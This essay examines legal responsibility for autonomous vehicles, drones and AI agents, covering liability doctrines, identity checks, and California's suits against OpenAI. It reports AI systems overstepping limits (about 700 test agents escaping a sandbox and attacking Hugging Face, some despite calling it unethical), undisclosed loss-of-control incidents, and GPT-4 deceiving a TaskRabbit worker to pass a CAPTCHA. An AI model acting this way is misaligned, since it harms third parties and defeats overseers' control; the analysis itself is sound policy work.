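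The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take the controls but is not driving. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the user does not do so within the time allowed. Because that signal could come at any moment, the user still needs a licence and has to stay sober.

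A robotaxi with passengers only in the back has no user-in-charge. It needs a *licensed operator*, a company that must detect and deal with problems during a journey, such as a breakdown. One company can be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity.

| Driver's duty or liability | Car with a user-in-charge | Car without one |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, speed and obeying traffic rules | Authorised self-driving entity | Authorised self-driving entity |
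| Holding a licence and staying sober | User-in-charge | Nobody in the car |
| Responding when the car cannot continue | User-in-charge, after a warning | Licensed operator |
| Insurance and roadworthiness | Mainly the user-in-charge | Mainly the licensed operator |
| Prosecution for careless or dangerous driving | Nobody, while the car drives itself | Nobody, while the car drives itself |

The biggest gap is in criminal law. A human who kills someone through careless driving can go to prison, but if a self-driving car does the same, the company may face a fine, an order to fix the problem or the loss of its authorisation. Prosecutors could still charge the company with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part.

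The Act does make it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier sentences if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The manager whom a company nominates to answer for that information can also be convicted and sent to prison, but no individual can be imprisoned for how the car drove. The offences would cover conduct like that alleged against Cruise.

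Smaller duties can also be left with nobody responsible for them. British drivers must generally make sure that passengers under 14 wear seat belts. In a robotaxi carrying two twelve-year-olds, nobody obviously takes over that duty. The operator could, but it would need a camera in the cabin and a way to stop the car.

Most of the Act is not yet in operation, so there is no evidence of how well the division works. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with small passenger trials before then.

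### Treaties that require a driver or a master

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Britain and most of Europe but not the United States, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 *bis*, an amendment that took effect in July 2022, treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operation.

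The amendment removes an obstacle but leaves each country to decide who is responsible. Its effect also stops at the border, so a car that lawfully drives itself in one country may need a human driver again when it enters a neighbour that has no such rules.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships, with a voluntary version scheduled for 2026 and a binding one for 2032. Its working groups agreed early on that every ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is, though the master need not always be on board. This requirement is easier to afford at sea than on the road, because a large cargo ship earns enough to pay for a qualified master ashore. A robotaxi company that hired one driver per car would save nothing by removing the driver from the car.

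### From a pilot's certificate to a company's permit

Drones show the move from licensed person to registered operator most clearly, because the American rules for both have been written and can be compared. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified commercial drone pilots individually since 2016, under rules called Part 107. A pilot has to pass a knowledge test, is responsible for the flight, and normally flies one drone at a time. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds and stay within the pilot's sight. Flights beyond the pilot's sight need a waiver, which the FAA grants one mission at a time, according to DroneXL (2026). These limits make it impractical for a company to deliver thousands of parcels a day.

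In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds to fly routinely beyond the pilot's sight. The rule would not require an individual pilot's certificate for these flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the company operating the drones would become responsible for training, and would have to employ operations supervisors to oversee safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a company could do lower-risk work, such as delivering parcels, with an operating permit, but would need an operating certificate for larger or riskier operations.

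DLA Piper (2025) notes that certain personnel would need a security assessment from the Transportation Security Administration. The government would therefore still check whether these people are a security threat, but leave their employer to judge their competence.

Replacing a certified pilot with a flight coordinator trained by the company leaves a weaker gatekeeper, in Kraakman's terms. A certified pilot who is told to fly in dangerous wind has a good reason to refuse, because the certificate belongs to the pilot and the FAA can take it away. The coordinator has less to lose by agreeing and perhaps more to lose by refusing, since the company's qualification may be worth little to another employer.

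The FAA's approach still makes sense for flights that software controls. If a drone crashes because of a badly planned route or a faulty battery, the coordinator watching a screen probably could not have prevented it. A permit puts the duty on the company, which chose the route and maintained the battery. But this works well only if the FAA inspects companies closely enough to notice bad training and maintenance before a crash.

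An executive order required a final Part 108 rule by April 2, 2026, but the FAA did not send one to the White House for review until July 10 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on December 3, close to a December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until it takes effect, drone companies need either a certified pilot who can see the aircraft or special permission from the FAA. The final text may differ from the proposal.

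### How many cars can one person supervise?

When a driverless car encounters something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request for help to a remote worker. Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Its supervision ratio, the number of vehicles for each remote worker on duty, was therefore about 43. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so there was about one hour of agent time on duty for every 34 rides.

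Remote assistance workers are not drivers in the usual sense. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress its remote staff had never driven its cars on American roads. They give advice, and the software determines whether and how the car acts on it. The driverless truck company Aurora similarly said, in letters published by Senator Markey's office, that its trucks act on a suggestion only when the software can find a safe way to do so.

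One agent for every 43 cars can be adequate on a normal day. If each of 3,000 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, and their problems are unrelated, about 30 cars will need help at any moment. The number will rarely exceed 50, so 70 agents are enough. The calculation fails when many cars have the same problem at once. If 1,000 cars ask for help within a few minutes and each request takes two minutes, the 70 agents will need almost half an hour to answer them all.

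Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. According to the Assembly briefing, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the streets.

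Regulators could set a minimum ratio of remote operators to vehicles. China long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress, though it has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. A fixed ratio is a crude proxy for safety because it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. It would burden a company with good software and might let a company with bad software use too few staff.

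California regulates the response time instead. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know what the car is doing. This rule is closer to what the public needs, and a company can meet it with more staff or with software that gets stuck less often. It will be hardest to meet during another citywide failure, when a company that normally answers in ten seconds could again leave callers waiting.

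California has also kept some of the old licensing rules for remote workers. Remote drivers, who can control the car directly, and remote assistants, who only advise it, both need a driver's licence. Remote drivers must have held theirs for three years and have no points for negligent driving. But the DMV accepts foreign licences, so remote staff can work abroad, where California can do little to discipline them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has asked federal officials to investigate, partly because some of the staff are overseas.

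A driving licence is also weak evidence that someone can work as a remote assistant. The driving test checks whether someone can steer, brake and read the road from behind a windscreen. A remote assistant has to understand a car's situation quickly from its cameras and choose advice the software can use. Companies do their own vetting (Waymo's includes tests of spatial recognition), but the state has no test designed for the work.

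### Is a company fine weaker than points on a licence?

A human driver has good reason to fear traffic tickets, because the driver pays the fines personally and, in California, four points within a year can lead to a suspended licence. A company can treat fines as a running cost. Waymo's San Francisco parking fines averaged about $52,000 a month while it provided over a million trips a month in California. That is about five cents a trip, or ten cents if only half the trips were in San Francisco, which is clearly too little to matter much to the business. Waymo's tickets rose from about 11 a week in 2024 to more than 100 a week over the following year and a half, but its fleet also grew a lot, so the increase does not prove that the fines had no effect.

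Giving points to the company instead would be hard. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. An ordinary driver covers 13,000 miles a year, so the fleet drives as much as about 16,000 people. A four-point limit for the whole company would ban it within days, even if its cars drove much better than humans. Multiplying the limit by 16,000 would let it commit more than 60,000 one-point violations a year. A violation rate per mile would be fairer, but regulators would need a human rate for comparison, and nobody knows how many illegal U-turns people make that police don't see.

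Defenders of company liability reply that a company can correct its whole fleet with a software update, while a ticket might improve only one person's driving. In 2021 a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after tiny rounding errors shut down its driving system. California took away the company's permit, and Pony.AI fixed the code in all three affected vehicles. The federal regulator accepted the fix as sufficient.

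In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall after Texas officials documented at least 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Fortune (2025). A fault in shared software had caused the same dangerous behavior in many cars. The same shared software that allows a company to correct a whole fleet at once can also spread an error across it.

Then, in June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo cars were recalled because they might enter construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem came back, and in one later incident three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California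 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision.

A rounding error has a definite fix that engineers can check. Recognising every arrangement of cones, barriers and closed ramps is much more open-ended, and an update can solve the reported cases but miss the next one. The promise of fleet-wide correction is therefore more convincing for simple faults than for errors of judgement, which are the ones that resemble bad human driving.

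The freeway ban was a much stronger sanction than any fine so far. Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Until then, it can test there with a trained specialist in the car. The public reports don't connect the ban to AB 1777's notices. The DMV imposed the ban through Waymo's permit, and it could let the cars stay on ordinary streets because the April rules had given it a milder option than revocation.

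## Who answers when an AI agent breaks a rule?

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because Waymo needs a permit to run them. Most AI agents work without a permit, so when one deletes a stranger's files, the victim has no registered operator to look up and must persuade a court that some person or company is responsible. Courts can decide this under four old doctrines: agency, vicarious liability, negligence and product liability. Judges developed them for human workers and manufactured goods, and some are hard to apply to software.

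### Four ways to reach a principal

Agency law mainly concerns agreements. An agent's deal binds the principal if the principal authorised it, or if the principal's behaviour led the other side to reasonably think so. In the United States, software can make binding contracts under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, provided its action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds. The Act leaves courts to decide when that is so. If a shop's AI agent sells a $400 bicycle for $200, the shop probably has to honour the price, because it put the agent in charge of sales. It probably wouldn't have to honour a price of $4, because the buyer should have realised it was a mistake.

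Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying this rule to AI agents would help victims most, because they would not have to show what the company did wrong. But the employee must first have committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as trespass. O'Keefe points out that, strictly speaking, an AI agent cannot commit a tort because it has no legal duties to breach.

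Negligence law avoids this problem because it applies only to the people and companies around the agent. The victim has to show that one of them failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was a foreseeable result. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and found the airline negligent for not making sure its website was accurate.

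Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to implement it.

### One deletion, three causes

Suppose a property manager tells an AI agent to delete duplicate records by the end of the day and not to ask questions. A small software firm built the agent on a large AI developer's model, gave it access to the building's whole server, and turned off the confirmation step. The developer had found in testing that the model sometimes deletes files without checking them, but did not warn anyone. The agent deletes the appointment records of a dentist who rents an office in the building, and the dentist loses $100,000 of business.

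Agency law does not help the dentist, because the dentist never dealt with the agent and the manager never told it to delete the dentist's files. Vicarious liability fails for the reason O'Keefe gives. The European directive would not help either, because it does not cover the loss of data used professionally. That leaves negligence. The dentist has a plausible claim against the manager, who discouraged questions, the software firm, which removed a safeguard, and the developer, which kept quiet about a known fault.

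Suppose a jury assigns 10 per cent of the blame to the manager, 60 per cent to the software firm and 30 per cent to the developer, and the software firm is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the dentist gets $40,000. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, so the dentist could collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which could then ask the manager to contribute. The developer could also argue that the loss is purely financial, which American courts often refuse to compensate in negligence cases. The dentist might then have to show that deleting files counts as damaging property.

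### The defence that California abolished

Since January 2026, none of the three defendants can argue in California that the agent acted on its own. The state's Assembly Bill 316 passed its last Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Its text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the developer, the software firm and the manager.

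The law still allows every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the dentist still has to prove that somebody was careless. A developer can also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which is much like the defence the law bars but is still allowed. That argument should weaken over time, because each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

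### Rules that depend on what somebody knew

San Francisco can fine Waymo for a badly parked car without asking what anybody intended, because parking rules impose a strict duty, one that depends only on what happened. Strict duties are easy to extend to AI agents if the law names somebody to pay. Many serious offences also require proof of what a person knew or intended, which makes them much harder to apply to AI agents.

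The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says that Congress wrote the statute's mental-state requirements for human beings, and that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI agent does the hacking. British law has a similar gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that the Computer Misuse Act does not seem to apply to someone who had no idea that an agent would attack another system.

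Responsibility is easy to assign when someone tells an AI agent to hack a bank, because the agent is simply a tool. According to Baker McKenzie, a presidential executive order of June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, for example by using agents to obtain data illegally. But an executive order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove, so it does nothing about an agent that hacks without instructions.

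Intent is also fairly easy to prove when a company designed its agent to do the disputed act. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. The main dispute in that case is about permission, particularly whether a customer can authorise an agent that Amazon has not allowed in. A district court sided with Amazon at an early stage, but its order is on hold during an appeal. The appeal court heard argument in June (Kerr, 2026, *AI Agents and the CFAA*).

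Responsibility is hard to assign when an AI agent commits what would be a crime but nobody wanted it to. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical bot that robs a bank after its owner tells it to make as much money as possible. The law can convict someone who commits a crime through an innocent helper, such as by sending a child to steal a purse, but only if they intended the crime. That rule doesn't cover the bot's owner, who didn't intend a robbery.

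Prosecutors could try to prove wilful blindness, which the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes as consciously avoiding confirmation of incriminating facts. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that simply failed to read its logs would not meet this standard.

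The concept of knowledge is even harder to apply when a company runs many agents. Suppose a company's tests show that one agent in 100 will try to enter a system without authorization, and the company then runs 1,000 of them. If the agents behave independently, the chance that none will try is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The company can be practically certain that an attempt will happen, but it does not know when or against whom. Courts have usually handled this kind of statistical knowledge under negligence law. For example, a builder of skyscrapers can be almost as sure that some worker will get hurt, but the injury is not considered intentional.

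Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should hold AI systems and the people who use them to objective standards of behaviour, rather than ask about intent. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, goes further and proposes making a company liable for whatever its AI does. Where an offence requires intent, courts would look for it in the AI's own conduct. This would make the bank-robbing bot's owner liable, but companies could also be convicted of acts they had tried hard to prevent. Such liability seems acceptable when it leads to compensation, but much harder to justify when it leads to prison.

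### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when about 700 of them escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing.

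The chief executive of Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, said the company would not take legal action. In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. That law applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to, so LASST has to show what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that OpenAI acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

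LASST also relies on AB 316, which may not help it much. The statute removes a defence, but LASST must still prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. The statute also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

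California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a stronger set of claims against OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mostly about decisions people made before the attack. The state accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignoring signs that agents had already escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards. It says these choices broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

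Neither claim requires the state to prove that anybody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Knowledge of the danger still matters for the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The companies did not have to know which children it would poison. Bonta's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

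The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a violation, and a million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, because they could affect how the company tests its next model.

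OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fairness complaint is reasonable, but it does not help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The state is relying on general laws that long predate AI agents. California's new law on frontier AI did not even require OpenAI to report the incident, as KQED noted.

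### Should the agent itself have to obey the law?

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that developers instead build agents that refuse to break the law, even when their principals tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their principals too much, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

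They do not expect agents to obey every law perfectly. The priority would be basic rules, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. An agent could sometimes take a legal risk, as people do. They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work, because legal immunities often prevent people from suing officials. A public agency might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

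The authors admit that an agent without legal duties has no law to follow. The simplest solution is a legal fiction that treats an agent as having broken the law whenever a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. O'Keefe compares this to calling a king's actions unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him.

O'Keefe prefers to give agents actual duties, though not rights. An agent may soon be able to talk to hundreds of people at once or hand work to copies of itself, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The fiction that the agent is human also fails for new laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them. Actual duties would also repair vicarious liability, because courts could then say that the agent had committed a tort.

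But an agent has nothing to lose, so a duty would have little effect unless developers could build agents that reliably obey it. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging. LASST's complaint cites a finding by the research organisation METR that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but the attack went ahead. These agents were experimental and lacked some of OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about products on sale, though it does show that an agent can recognise a limit and still break it.

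Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that it is a mistake to manage software with duties and penalties designed for people. They treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much of their solution relies on APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. A bank's API could let an agent pay bills of up to $500 and reject everything else, whatever the agent's instructions, which is more control than most employers have over a human employee.

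They would also train agents to be loyal to their users, which they say current training neglects, and have agents explain planned actions so that users can stop or correct them. They conclude that, with these improvements, existing law and technical controls are enough. This is convincing for shopping and travel, where an agent can do little unless a business cooperates. It is less convincing for agents that are good at getting around technical limits. OpenAI had also relied on a technical barrier, and about 700 agents got past it.

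### When there is no principal to reach

Every doctrine described so far needs a person or company that a court can reach. The principal could be hard to identify if they ran a downloaded model on a server rented under a false name and paid for in cryptocurrency. They could also live in a country that ignores foreign judgments. Police already face both problems in ordinary online fraud, but a company with no people in it would be a newer one.

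The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law may already let software act, in effect, as a legal person. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of business that is legally separate from its owners, who are called members. One person sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular software system decides, and then resigns as a member. If the company continues to exist, the software can in effect own property, make contracts and sue, although no law has made it a person.

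The obvious objection is that many state laws dissolve an LLC once it has had no members for 90 days. Bayern replied that in some states this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can change. He also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. Lynn LoPucki agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible. He thought they would be especially attractive to criminals, and that competition between states for company registrations would make states slow to ban them.

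Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, arguing that courts would not read LLC laws in a way their drafters never intended. He is probably right about how a judge would react to an openly memberless company that had hurt somebody. But by then the company might have been trading for years, because the officials who register LLCs rarely check how these companies make decisions. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

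Even if Bayern is right, a victim could still sue the company and seize its assets, and the state could dissolve it. Its founder would remain liable for any carelessness in setting it up. In practice, though, the company might hold only $5,000 and the founder might be impossible to find.

Finding the founder became harder in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting under the Corporate Transparency Act. The Act had required most small American companies, originally expected to make up most of about 32 million reporting companies, to name anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the company or had substantial control over it. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name the person who filed their registration papers. A memberless LLC formed under those rules would have had no owner to report, but it would have had to name the filer,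 and the Treasury expected every company to identify at least one person in control. The duty now applies only to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, and they do not have to name American owners.

The old rule would have made it illegal to run an ownerless company in secret and given investigators a name to start with. It would not have stopped a determined criminal, who could have lied on the form. State records are a poor substitute because the name on them often belongs to a firm that files papers for thousands of customers.

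States could require every company to have at least one human manager, as Britain has required at least one human director since 2008. A well-known weakness of the British rule is that some people are paid to be directors of companies they know nothing about. Like Cigna's doctors, they supply a name without doing the work the law expects of them.

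## Do identity requirements still work when agents hold the accounts?

When someone logged in with a password, an online shop could usually assume that a human was at the keyboard, that this person was the account holder, and that the account holder wanted whatever the account then ordered. These assumptions were never certain, because people have always shared passwords. They become even less reliable once customers give their passwords to AI agents.

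OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that became available to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers on December 2, 2026. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), they can sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that finds that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

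The store receives this request from a logged-in account, so it knows which customer is asking. It can't tell from the login whether a person or a Dot filled in the form. It also can't tell whether the customer approved this refund, because the approval happened in ChatGPT. If the customer later denied asking for the refund, the store would have only a login record, which would look the same whether or not the customer had asked.

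OpenAI is stricter about purchases. Its ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. That is good evidence that the user authorised the purchase. But it covers only payments made through the Wallet, so it doesn't help a business that receives a request to cancel a subscription or change a delivery address. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Even before then, someone who approves 30 purchases a week by fingerprint may give each one little scrutiny, as Cigna's doctors did with claims.

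### What the existing checks prove

Banks have the strictest identity checks most people encounter. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are before serving them. An American bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. The rules are meant to give investigators a name when they trace stolen or laundered money.

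KYC is much better at showing who opened an account than who is using it later. Criminals exploit this by borrowing or stealing the credentials of someone who has passed the check, or by having a front person pass it for them. Employers have the same problem. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies under the identities of real Americans. The companies had checked who they were hiring, but other people did the work.

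AI agents make a front person more useful. Somebody who lends their name to an account no longer has to operate it, and one organiser can use agents to run thousands of borrowed accounts. Banks try to catch this by watching for unusual behaviour, such as payments made faster than any human could make them. That signal gets weaker when honest customers use agents too. OpenAI says that payment and risk systems will need to recognise legitimate purchases by agents, so they can no longer treat all automation as a sign of fraud.

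Websites that only need to keep out bots often use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. Passing it shows only that something solved the puzzle. Andrew Searles and colleagues tested about 1,400 people on the puzzles in common use in 2023 and found that published bots were generally faster and more accurate. Bots can also get past puzzles they cannot solve, because their operators can hire people to solve them. In tests before its release in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by sending a false message that it had poor eyesight.

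CAPTCHAs have also become over-inclusive. Being a bot was a reasonable proxy for abuse when most bots were unwelcome, but CAPTCHAs also stop a Dot sent by its user to buy a kettle. OpenAI now asks businesses to make sure their websites don't block agents by accident.

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so neither the websites nor the issuer can compare records to follow a person from one site to another. A website can still limit each person to one account, because a person's pseudonym on that site stays the same.

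The credential proves that a person is behind an account, but not that the person is the one acting. Holders can pass it to an agent, and its designers suggest using it to vouch for agents. Its main effect is to make fake accounts more expensive. Someone who wants 10,000 of them today needs little more than software. If each account required a credential, they would need 10,000 people willing to lend theirs, which would cost $200,000 at $20 each. This would put off most spammers, though probably not a government trying to influence an election.

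| Check | Is a human acting? | Which human? | Did that human authorise this act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Unknown | Account holder, or anyone with the password | Unknown |
| Bank KYC | Only shown when the account opens | Person who opened the account | Unknown |
| CAPTCHA | Weak evidence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Personhood credential | A human obtained it but may not be acting | Hidden on purpose | Unknown |
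| ChatGPT Wallet approval | Yes, when approving | Person whose face or fingerprint the device accepts | Yes, for one purchase |

### Who visited Amazon?

On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit addressed who is acting when an agent uses a customer's account, in Amazon's lawsuit over the AI assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet. The dispute had been mainly about permission, but the court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all.

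The assistant's technical design was crucial to the ruling. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser on the user's own machine communicates with Amazon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the court read that word as meaning a person. It held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It was therefore the user who had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

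The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. It reached the same result under California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly but still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

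The ruling lifted a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges kept the decision narrow, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as in tort. Ropes & Gray warns that courts might treat an agent differently if it contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. That distinction would be strange, because a shopper who asks an agent to buy a kettle may not know or care where the software runs.

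Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, but those terms bind its customers. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity is not liable. A shop that wants to stop an AI company's product may now have to threaten its own customers, and few will want to.

The case also shows why agents may not identify themselves voluntarily. Perplexity had declined to label its assistant's activity in the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to a website. Amazon wanted the label so that it could block the assistant. Steele notes that other retailers and service providers have banned agents too. Agents that identify themselves can lose access they would have had by looking like their users, so a system of agent identifiers needs to offer some benefit to agents that identify themselves honestly.

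### Identifiers on financial orders

Financial exchanges have made identifiers work for automated trading, mainly because nobody can trade without one. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, requires everyone who enters orders on its electronic platform to have a unique operator identifier, and nobody may use another person's. When a program sends the orders, the identifier belongs to the person or team that operates the program. A separate field shows whether a human entered the order or a program generated it.

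European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require trading firms to identify the program as well. A firm must give each algorithm a designation unique to its code or trading strategy and use it consistently. The records separately identify the client, the person or algorithm that decided to make the trade, and the one that executed it. Exchanges must keep order data for at least five years.

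Suppose a firm sells a pension fund's shares during a sudden price fall. The record might show that the firm's algorithm 17 decided to sell and that algorithm 4 chose the timing. A regulator could then ask for every order that algorithm 4 handled that morning, even if it was trading for 50 clients on six exchanges. The client's name alone would not show that the same faulty program had handled all of those orders.

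Firms comply because the exchange controls access to its market. It takes orders only from members or from customers whom members have agreed to answer for. The exchange can reject an order with a missing identifier, and it can fine or suspend a member. CME has fined firms whose traders shared identifiers. Complying also takes little effort, since the identifier adds only a few characters to a message the firm already sends. And firms want good records so they can trace their own mistakes.

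An online shop has much less power than an exchange because it has no list of members, and a customer whose agent it rejects can shop elsewhere. The European rules also leave each firm to decide what counts as one algorithm. This is manageable when programmers release a new version every few months, but it gets harder if a firm uses a language model whose instructions change every morning, because the strategy may change even though the code stays the same.

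### How an agent identifier would work

An agent identifier is a credential or record that links an action to the AI agent that took it and to that agent's principal. Designs differ, but most have the same five stages. Suppose a bakery wants an agent to order its ingredients.

1. Issue. The company that runs the agent gives it two linked cryptographic keys. The agent uses the private key to sign its orders, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature.

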